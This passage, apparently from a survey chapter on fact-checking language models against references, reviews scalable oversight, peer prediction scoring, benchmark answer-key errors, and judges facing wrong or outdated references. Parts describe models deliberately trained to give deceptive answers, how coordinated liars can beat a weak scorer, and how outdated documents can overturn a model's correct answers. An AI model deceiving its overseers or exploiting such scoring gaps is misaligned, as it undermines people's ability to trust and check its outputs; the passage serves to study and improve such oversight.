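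These cues help a judge choose between a model and an encyclopedia, or between two different models. They help much less in the form of debate that Irving and colleagues propose, where the debaters can be two copies of one model. The copies have the same record and credentials, and training rewards both equally for winning. The judge then has only the arguments to go on, so a correct ruling depends on whether the judge can tell a sound reply from a merely skilful one.

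### Testing oversight while experts hold the answers

A developer can test judges on questions that someone else can answer. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments that came to be called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. On medical questions, for instance, a model may know more than most laypeople but less than doctors. The laypeople try to get good answers from the model without a doctor's help, and doctors then grade the results. If a method of oversight works, the laypeople's answers should be close to those the doctors would have given.

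Samuel Bowman and colleagues carried out an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the overseer. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They could discuss each question with a chatbot that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the chatbot alone.

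This shows that people can get more out of an unreliable model than they would by accepting its answers. However, the chatbot was not trying to mislead them, and the result might have been different if it had been. Experts also graded the answers, so any mistake in their answer key affects the method's measured success. The method may work on questions that doctors can answer but fail on questions that no doctor can, where a judge's mistakes would go unnoticed.

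### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction needs no answer key and no judge who understands the answers. Economists developed it to reward honest reporting when nobody can check the reports. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely each answer is. This scorer then reads one model's answer and estimates the others again. If *s* is the model that receives the score and *t* is the model whose answer the scorer predicts, then *s* earns

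log Pr(answer of *t* | answer of *s*) − log Pr(answer of *t*)

Suppose three models are asked to name the capital of Australia. Ann and Ben answer "Canberra", and Cal, which was told to deceive, answers "Sydney". The scorer starts by giving each city a 40% probability. After reading any answer, it raises the city named there to 80% and lowers the other to 20%. Scores use base-2 logarithms, so doubling an answer's probability adds one point and halving it subtracts one. If we ignore how well each answer predicts itself, Ann gains a point for making Ben's answer more likely and loses one for making Cal's less likely, for a total of 0. Ben also gets 0. Cal loses a point for each of the other two answers, for a total of −2.

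So far this only rewards agreement with the majority, but an informative answer can do better. If Ann adds that people often name Sydney because it is the largest city, the scorer might leave Sydney at 40% and still raise Canberra to, say, 60%. Ann would lose nothing on Cal and gain 0.6 points on Ben. Qiu and colleagues expect well-informed answers to have this advantage generally, because someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The method also worked in their tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models.

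In their main training experiment, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, rewarding the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters, although the scorer had only 0.135 billion. Three of the four models that supplied answers were honest.

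Peer prediction generally resisted deception better as the size gap between the scorer and the models it scored widened. It still worked when the gap exceeded 100 times, whereas ordinary judge models did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from an honest witness and loses little from a dishonest one, but a juror who can't has to rely on the testimony, so the difference between the two witnesses is easier to see.

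The same pattern appears in the test of whether the scores track correct answers. The table gives the correlation between the score and whether the answer was right, for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scorer or judge (billion parameters) | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
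| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but with the largest scorer the correlation was negative, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A developer who has a capable judge model should therefore probably use it directly. The effect of scorer size is also uneven. When the answers came from honest and deceptive copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one.

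Two theorems support the method. The first assumes that all the models and scorers start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, which means that no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. The second theorem lets the starting beliefs differ, as long as they are independent draws from one population and the differences are bounded. In return, it needs many models. For a slightly modified version of the scoring, the number of answering models *n* and the number of scorers *m* must both satisfy

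*m*, *n* ≥ (16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε*) log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |𝒜|/*δ*)

Here *I*₀ limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, *L*₀ limits how far starting beliefs differ, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − *δ*, no model can then gain more than *ε* by lying. With four possible answers, *I*₀ = *L*₀ = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula requires at least 1,474 models and as many scorers. The training experiment used four models and one scorer, so this theorem doesn't explain its success.

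Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies. When at least two of four models were deceptive, a scorer with 7 billion parameters gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A scorer with 0.36 billion parameters still gave the honest models higher scores when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

An error that all the models honestly share is a different problem, because the theorems define honesty as reporting what a model believes. If Ann and Ben sincerely believed that the capital was Sydney and Cal correctly answered "Canberra", the same calculation would give Cal −2. The scores would be identical because the formula doesn't use the correct answer.

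This may matter most for the facts people look up in encyclopedias. Average peer prediction scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. A group of models trained before January 2026 would all honestly name Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president. A model with newer information would probably score worst, unless its answer also helped the scorer predict that the others would be out of date.

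## When model and reference disagree, which is wrong?

The four views differ on what to do when a claim contradicts its reference, and the best advice depends on which of the two is usually wrong. Researchers have measured this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some estimate what share of all entries in a reference are wrong, while others count the errors only among entries that models dispute.

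The second share can be much higher than the first, and it depends on the model as well as the reference. Suppose 5% of an answer key is wrong, the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, and we set aside questions that both get wrong. If the model errs on 30% of questions, the key is at fault in 11% of their disagreements. If the model errs on 5%, the key is at fault in half of them, and if the model errs on 1%, in 84%. For a key with error rate *k* and a model with error rate *m*,

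odds that the key is at fault = *k*/(1 − *k*) × (1 − *m*)/*m*

So an answer key that was reliable enough to check the models of 2023 may not be reliable enough to check those of 2026, even if the key hasn't changed.

### How many entries are wrong

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-verification datasets. Each example has a document, a statement, and a label recording whether the document supports the statement. The researchers found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and judged another 159 examples (9.1%) ambiguous. Both figures are minimums, because people inspected only 344 of the examples.

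In one ambiguous case, the statement and the document use different nicknames for Manchester United, "Red Devils" and "United". The right label depends on how much football knowledge a checker may use. Among the clear errors, false rejections seem to have been more common. The number of examples labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897 even though the researchers also removed the ambiguous ones, so they must have corrected more labels from "not supported" to "supported" than the other way.

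Correcting the labels changed the checkers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth, while OpenAI's much larger o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck led o1 by less than a point on the original labels but trailed it by four points on the corrected ones.

A related problem is that some Wikipedia pages contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English edition. Their system, CLAIRE, searched the encyclopedia for passages that conflicted with each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0%). Contradictions were about three times as common in history articles as in mathematics articles, though the sample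 is small for that comparison.

The true rate of contradictions may be higher, since CLAIRE can miss some. But a contradiction rate differs from an error rate. A contradiction shows that at least one of two passages is wrong, but not which one, and the rate leaves out mistakes that no other page contradicts.

Datasets built on Wikipedia have the same problem. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia's text and tables, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. One of them dates the first Duke of Châtellerault to 1492. A table on the page about the title gives 1492 as the year it was created, but the page's text gives 1515, and 1492 is the year the first duke was born. The verdict depends on which passage the checker reads, as with the awards for *Kick*.

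Error rates are far higher in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote to test leading models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review every question. The specialists accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. These counts overstate the share of wrong answers, because some of the revised items had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. On the items where the specialists changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2 scored 14% with the original versions and 52% with the revised ones.

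Two audits from September 2026 checked the exam's physics questions. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, reviewed 99 of them closely and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. They did not select for questions that models had failed, so 16% is the closest figure here to an ordinary error rate, at least for physics questions that need several steps and have an exact answer.

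In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found defects in at least 86 of 202 questions (43%). Their count includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, but some of the defects are plain mistakes. One question asks for (1 − cos *θ*₁₄)/(1 − cos *θ*₃₄), where each *θ* is the angle between two stars. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, but the official answer was −√2. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer agreed with it.

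### When models dispute an entry

The largest recent count of disputed entries comes from cybersecurity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight sets of test questions, 48,662 in all. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on one that differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then searched official vulnerability databases, technical standards and similar sources, and ruled on 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions. It found the key wrong in 238 cases, the key right in 653, and both the key and the models wrong in 16. It could not decide the other 91.

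Two people checked 50 of these verdicts. They confirmed 46, found two wrong and could not settle the other two from the evidence GPT-5.4 had cited. If most of the keys had been wrong, a verifier this accurate would have found more than 24% of them wrong, so the key was clearly more likely than the model to be right here.

Some of the 238 errors are indisputable. One question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The correct answer is 52, but the key gives 60. Other errors are judgement calls. In one, the key's severity rating for a software flaw matches one of two official assessments in the US vulnerability database. GPT-5.4 used the other assessment, which fits the description of the flaw better, and marked the key wrong.

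Berriche and colleagues warn against reading 24% as the error rate of the whole benchmarks, because they selected the questions by looking for disagreement. The 238 errors make up 0.5% of all the questions, which is a rough minimum for the overall error rate.

The result in physics was the opposite. Ansari and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol try each Humanity's Last Exam question up to five times and sent physicists the 98 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt. The model was at fault in eight of them.

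| Disputed entries | Number examined | Reference at fault | Model at fault | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity questions (Berriche and colleagues) | 998 | 24% | 65% | 11% undecided or both wrong |
| Documents and statements (Seo and colleagues) | 344 | 34% | 20% | 46% ambiguous |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics (Ansari and colleagues) | 98 | 88% | 8% | 4% grading errors |

Much of the gap between the first and last rows probably comes from the models. Several of the ten in the cybersecurity study were small, and a majority of weak models can share a misconception, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest available. The answer keys also differ, since many cybersecurity answers come straight from a public database, while each physics answer depended on an expert's own difficult derivation. The physicists also counted ambiguity as the benchmark's fault, whereas Seo and colleagues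 put it in a separate column.

Sometimes the model and the key agree, but the grader marks the model wrong. In another physics set, the key gives the tension in a rope as √6*P*/18 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave *P*/(3√6), which is the same number. The automatic grader compared how the two expressions looked and gave no credit. Across three sets of physics exercises, 91 of 152 rejections were grader mistakes of this kind, and only four were due to errors by the model. A developer who finds a model failing a test should check for grader errors before deciding whether to trust the key.

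### Mistakes that the model and the key share

Like Audit-then-Score, most of these audits begin with a disagreement and so miss any error that the models and the key share. Memorisation is one of several possible causes of such errors. Answer keys are often public, and as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out, a model may have seen them in training. A model that memorised a wrong label will repeat it and appear to confirm it. To test for this, the paper proposes checking whether a model's accuracy drops on the items whose labels experts later corrected.

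New datasets also copy from old ones, so two answer keys that agree may have the same source. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from well-known question sets in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same item.

Models that audit image labels can miss many of the errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two AI judges checked the labels in a difficult image collection. In some parts of the collection, the judges together found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. In another part, ImageNet-A, they found almost none.

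Text datasets may contain a similar number of undetected errors. Seo and colleagues used four large models to look for problems and left about 1,400 examples uninspected. Nobody knows how many of those have wrong labels, but if 5% do, there are another 70 errors, and the error rate for the whole collection is nearly 11% instead of 6.7%.

The selection also affects the rankings. People could correct or remove an example only if at least one of the four models had contradicted its label, so these changes would tend to help models whose judgments resemble those of the four. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the comparison, but two of them come from OpenAI, as does o1. Part of MiniCheck's fall may be due to how the researchers found the errors.

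Using models to help settle the disputes introduces a second kind of circularity. GPT-5.4 was both the verifier and one of the ten models in the cybersecurity study. The physicists read a preliminary review written by AI before giving their own verdicts. When two of them reviewed the same question, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third settled the rest. Annotators for Seo and colleagues assessed a model's written reasoning instead of working from scratch. People who start from a fluent argument for one side may accept it too easily, as some of the experts in Huang and colleagues' study did.

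Even when models agree on an answer that contradicts the reference, the reference may be right. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats seven runs that agree on a different answer from the key as a reason to review the label, but not as evidence that the label is wrong, because the models may share a gap in their knowledge or misread the question in the same way. Zhai and colleagues likewise did not accept an answer merely because several models had reached it.

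The best remedy is to check some entries that nobody disputes. Someone who checks 100 of them at random and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% are wrong. That would be reassuring for a small dataset, but the cybersecurity benchmarks have about 47,500 unflagged questions. Three percent of those is over 1,400, six times the number of errors the audit confirmed. Ruling out the possibility that most of the errors are in unflagged questions would take a sample of several hundred.

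Yeadon and colleagues came closer to this remedy by reviewing every question in their set. CLAIRE avoids part of the problem by comparing two passages with each other, without a model having to determine which is true. It can't detect a mistake repeated on every page.

### When the reference has nothing to say

Many false claims are not contradicted by any reference. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Newspapers would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had any reason to publish an article saying that making the vaccine would not kill the sharks.

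Professional fact-checkers dealt with it by asking where the claim came from. It rested on the belief that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks, and they did not. Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers at PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or misleading claims of this general kind:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 |
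| A flaw in the source or reasoning behind it | 35 |
| An origin that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| No trustworthy evidence in its favour | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

An automatic checker that only looks for contradicting text could have handled the first group, about a quarter of the total. It may seem to do better in tests because it can find the fact-checkers' published articles, which serve as the counter-evidence that was missing before, and repeat their verdicts.

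The fact-checkers' method is harder to use on a language model. A journalist can usually trace a politician's claim to its origin. When a model cites a page, a checker can open it and see whether it supports the claim, but an answer from stored knowledge comes without a source to check.

Discrediting a claim's source also doesn't prove the claim false. Fact-checkers rejected a claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco were illiterate. Their reasons were that it came from a decade-old report by the US aid agency and that no comparable official statistics existed. The real figure could still have been close to 90%. Rejecting claims like this makes sense for PolitiFact, which chooses suspicious claims to check. In 2021, it found under 10% of them to be true or mostly true. If nearly all of a model's claims are true, the same policy would mostly reject true claims, as in the earlier example of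 mistaken rejections.

The region a claim is about also affects how much its absence from a reference means. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested three models on 600 news statements, half of them false, with 100 from each of six regions. The models judged each statement under three conditions: with the article it came from (or the fact-check that had refuted it), with a Wikipedia search tool, and with no documents. The study counts Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South.

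| Model and origin of the statements | With the right article | With Wikipedia | With no documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Global North | 99.7% | 42.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o, Global South | 97.7% | 23.3% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Global North | 99.0% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Global South | 98.3% | 34.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.3, Global North | 99.7% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3, Global South | 98.3% | 72.0% | 75.3% |

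All three models did worse with Wikipedia than without documents, and worst on statements from Africa, where GPT-4o scored 19%. There was a regional gap even without Wikipedia, which doubled the gap for Claude, widened it slightly for Llama and left it unchanged for GPT-4o.

These scores make the models look worse than they were, because Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as wrong. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 396 of the 600 statements. When it gave a verdict, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 94% from memory. It was more cautious with Wikipedia, and many of the statements concerned news events too minor for an encyclopedia.

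GPT-4o labeled 3 of the 300 true statements false and 213 unclear. FActScore and VeriScore merge these two labels, which would have failed 72% of the true statements. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones will search better, but they can't find evidence for a true statement if no page contains it.

### When to side with the reference

The reference is more likely to be right when its entries come from a maintained official record and the model disputing them is a middling one. In the cybersecurity audit, the answer key was right nearly three times as often as the models when they disagreed. Even in such cases, a checker should accept the model's answer if the model can point to a better document. For example, anyone can settle the packet question by checking the internet standard that defines the length field.

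When one of the strongest models repeatedly rejects an answer that a single expert derived, the reference is more likely to be wrong than the model, but the model may still be wrong. In the physics audit, the most common finding was a defective question or answer, and if a question has no unique answer, neither the model's answer nor the reference should count as correct. A reviewer should reread the question first, then work out the answer without looking at either one.

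Dates and figures in Wikipedia's history articles take less effort to check. Looking at a second page will often reveal a contradiction, and the two pages' sources may show which is right. When the reference doesn't cover a claim, "unclear" is usually the right verdict. The exception is a claim about an event that would certainly have been reported, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, which is probably false if the reference doesn't mention it. This exception applies less often to local news stories from Africa than to those from North America.

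Checking 50 disagreements by hand is enough for a developer to tell the cybersecurity case from the physics case. If the reference is wrong in 12 of them, it is probably wrong in between 14% and 37% of all disagreements, well below the 88% in the physics audit. The developer should repeat the check with each new model, because reference errors account for a larger share of disagreements as models improve.

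## Do checkers obey a reference they have reason to doubt?

A developer who knows how often a reference is wrong may still not know how the checker will respond to its errors. The results of three experiments seem to conflict. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reported that judges often overrule a wrong answer key. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that models abandon correct answers after reading an outdated document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) found that judges fail to notice that a document has been replaced when an official record doesn't list the replacement.

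### Answer keys swapped for wrong ones

Lee and colleagues took questions from four public datasets and swapped wrong answers into the answer keys. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the key might name Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible swap uses a mistake a person could make, such as saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. For each question, the researchers wrote one answer that matched the right key and one that matched the wrong key. Thirteen models graded both answers against both keys. A model that follows the key should accept the answer that matches it and reject the other.

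GPT-4o did so 98.5% of the time on science questions when it had the right key. With a randomly swapped key, the figure fell to 49.8%. That looks like guessing, but the breakdown shows a clear pattern:

| Judge, science questions, random wrong key | Followed the key overall | Accepted the false answer that matched the key | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
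| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |

GPT-4o rejected almost everything, including both false answers that agreed with the key and true answers that disagreed with it. Its independence from the key was therefore almost useless to a developer worried about false rejections. Qwen3 4B accepted most answers that matched either the key or the facts. Only Qwen2.5 72B came close to judging by its own knowledge, and it still accepted nearly half of the false answers.

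Lee and colleagues conclude that the fault persists as models become more capable. Their evidence is that larger models from the same family did no better and sometimes did worse. But GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the science questions (97.6% to 95.3%) and at most 2.8 points on any dataset. A reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 14 points on the same questions, while the ordinary version lost 49. Training a model to reason at length before it answers may therefore help, even though size alone doesn't seem to.

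Asking an ordinary model to reason in its reply is less effective. When GPT-4o had to explain its grade first, the drop for random swaps on science questions grew from 49 points to 66, although the drop for plausible swaps shrank from 22 to 18. The researchers read 50 cases in which, by their standard, the explanation had turned a correct grade into an incorrect one. In all 50, GPT-4o openly overrode the key. On the Mowgli question, it wrote that the key was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and graded the answer that matched the key as incorrect.

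Two further tests suggest that judges depart from the key because of their stored knowledge. When the researchers swapped in a wrong answer that matched the judge's stored knowledge, the judge followed the wrong key about as well as the right one. Judges also followed swapped keys more readily on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about stable ones. That is roughly how judges should behave on the weighing view, because a key that contradicts a model's memory is more likely to be right about this year's champion than about the number of planets.

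Such conflicts are uncommon with an ordinary answer key. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked by hand 30 grades given by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found only one mistake, where the judge had ignored the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the answer explained that the boy and the girl have no names. This was correct under one reading of the question, but the reference was based on another.

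### An official record with missing entries

Shah and colleagues tested a reference that is incomplete but contains no false answers. They used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which. For example, RFC 6312, on mobile networks and the newer internet addressing system, appeared in July 2011. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later and has the same title and abstract.

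A judge might see a question asking which document specifies this topic as of 2026-10-01, together with an answer that cites RFC 6312. It also sees the titles, dates and abstracts of RFC 6312 and the document that replaced it, but no sentence in the abstracts mentions the replacement. The judge must say whether the answer is valid on that date. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge rejected the answer because the cited document had been replaced, so a vague complaint about the content did not count.

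They wrote such an answer for each of 48 replaced documents. They also wrote 48 correct answers, each citing an RFC that a later one had updated but not replaced, to see whether judges would object to any old document with a newer related one. With a complete record of replacements, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, about as many as a simple lookup program would catch.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as in force. The first number in each table cell is how many of those 24 errors the judge caught. The second is how many of the 48 updated documents the judge wrongly called replaced or not yet published.

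| Shown with the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| The "in force" line as an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| The "in force" line with a warning about gaps | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

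Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. Performance also dropped when the record stated only that it held no replacement, which was true. Deleting a second random set of entries gave a similar result, though half of its 24 cases were the same as in the first.

Trusting the record may be reasonable, because nothing in the prompt suggested it had gaps. Suppose the two texts make a judge 90% sure that one document replaced the other. If the record lists 99% of replacements, an "in force" entry should lower that to about 8%. If the record lists only half of them, the judge should still be about 82% sure. A judge that assumes the record is nearly complete will miss the error, and a warning about gaps should make it rely more on the texts.

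The warning did that for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude also recovered its losses, but it had only eight catches to regain, so the change wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered five of its thirteen lost catches. The false alarms came back too. Shah and colleagues infer from this that the judges switched from the record to the texts instead of weighing the two. But a judge that did weigh them would also raise more false alarms, because an "in force" entry looks the same whether the record is right or has a gap.

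Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how many replacements are missing from the record. It let Gemini catch another 21 of the 24 errors (88%), but added false alarms on 6 of the 48 updated documents (13%). If answers cite replaced documents as often as updated ones, and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the warning does more good than harm for Gemini when the record lacks more than about one replacement in seven. For GPT-5.5, the threshold is about two in seven. Some of the false alarms may be defensible. All four judges objected to an answer that cited an older version of a routing protocol after a newer one had come out, although the publisher still lists the older document as in force.

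Shah and colleagues then gave the judges a way to report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none. Gemini, at least, could apparently detect a conflict in many of the cases it had earlier passed without comment.

### Documents that no longer apply

Ahmed and colleagues studied models that answer questions, not judges that grade the answers. They collected 317 cases in which the accepted answer had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. An older legal guide that describes the doctrine as current law was accurate when written but is now out of date.

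The researchers first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short outdated passage based on an official source. They call the second answer poisoned if the model no longer gives the current one.

A single passage overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't report which instruction GPT-5.5 received. The study's strongest instruction was to use the dated documentation and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation," so a model that gave an outdated answer under it was following instructions.

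But the effect also occurs without the instruction. On medical questions, with only a neutral heading giving the document's year, the passage overturned 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 75% and 66%. Labelling the passage "most current" without the instruction raised Qwen's rate to 61% but barely changed Llama's. When the instruction was present, the label made no detectable difference.

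Under the same instruction, up-to-date passages corrected 97 to 100% of the wrong medical answers across six open models and didn't make any correct answer wrong. As in PAVE, though, we can't tell much about a model's judgement from its acceptance of correct evidence if it accepts wrong evidence just as readily.

Recognising that a document is out of date may not be enough either. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded. But when it answered questions with these recommendations under the strongest instruction, it still got 35 wrong out of the 53 questions it had otherwise answered correctly. Its labels were also unreliable, because it called 39 of the 87 up-to-date recommendations superseded.

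### Stating when a document stopped applying

Since a publication date doesn't show when advice stopped applying, Ahmed and colleagues also tested models on 50 reversals where the old advice had a known end date. For each reversal, they showed the model the old document twice, once with a question date when the advice still applied and once with a date after it had ended. A model that used the dates properly would give the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one.

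The table shows the share of old answers while the document applied, minus the share after it stopped applying. A perfect model would score 100 points, and a model that ignored whether the document still applied would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
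| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Part of the improvement comes from making the task much easier. A model given only the dates has to know or guess when the advice changed, whereas the end date lets it simply compare two dates. The researchers traced the effect inside the two larger models and found that some of the components involved also help to compare ordinary numbers. Still, developers can put the result to use, since many laws and standards state an end date or come with a notice of replacement.

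Someone has to supply that information, and it may be incomplete. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the record was a list of such statements, and the judges relied on it so heavily that a missing entry was worse than no record. A system that states end dates should therefore distinguish a document that someone has confirmed is still in force from one for which it merely has no end date. Shah and colleagues' test of "no replacement recorded" suggests that cautious wording alone won't be enough and the checker needs an explicit warning about gaps.

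When end dates aren't available, a developer can try to keep outdated documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a search index with one current and two outdated documents for each question. A program then re-ranked the search results, giving half the weight to how well a document matched the question and half to how recent it was, and adding a small bonus for explicit wording about replacement.

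| Questions and model | Poisoned answers before re-ranking | After re-ranking, correct dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

Three of these four improvements were statistically significant, but more than half of the answers were still poisoned. Without dates, the results ranged from 4 points better to 1 point worse. With incorrect dates, the program never chose the current document, so it did worse than an ordinary search.

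### Taking the evidence away

The three experiments give models a reference that is wrong, outdated or incomplete. A different way to find out what a checker relies on is to remove the evidence it cites. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, call their version Fact-Ablated Evaluation. It works as follows:

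1. The checker reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this for four rounds.

If the verdict depends on the cited sentences, the checker should switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion. One claim in FEVER is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the sentence supporting this claim was deleted, a small Llama model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead.

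Deng and colleagues measure accuracy after each round as a share of the original accuracy. They define immediate sensitivity as 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, where *a*₀ is the accuracy with all the evidence and *a*₁ is the accuracy after the first deletion. A perfectly evidence-bound checker scores 1. The table instead shows the share of the original accuracy that remained, so lower is better by this standard.

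| Checker, FEVER claims | Original accuracy | Share left after one deletion | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | under 1% |

Some of the accuracy after the first deletion was probably legitimate because, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, the remaining sentences may still support the claim. GPT-4o mini kept 37% of its accuracy on scientific claims after one deletion but only 1% after four, which suggests that leftover evidence explained most of the accuracy after one deletion. On FEVER, it kept 22% after four deletions. Stored knowledge is a more likely explanation there because FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia.

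The fourth row seems to show that ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on claims with their evidence and correct verdicts, makes a checker much more accurate and almost unaffected by its evidence. But Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model may just have learned never to give that verdict. The model in the last row saw each training claim once with the evidence and once without it, and had to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. Either way, a developer couldn't tell these two checkers apart by accuracy alone.

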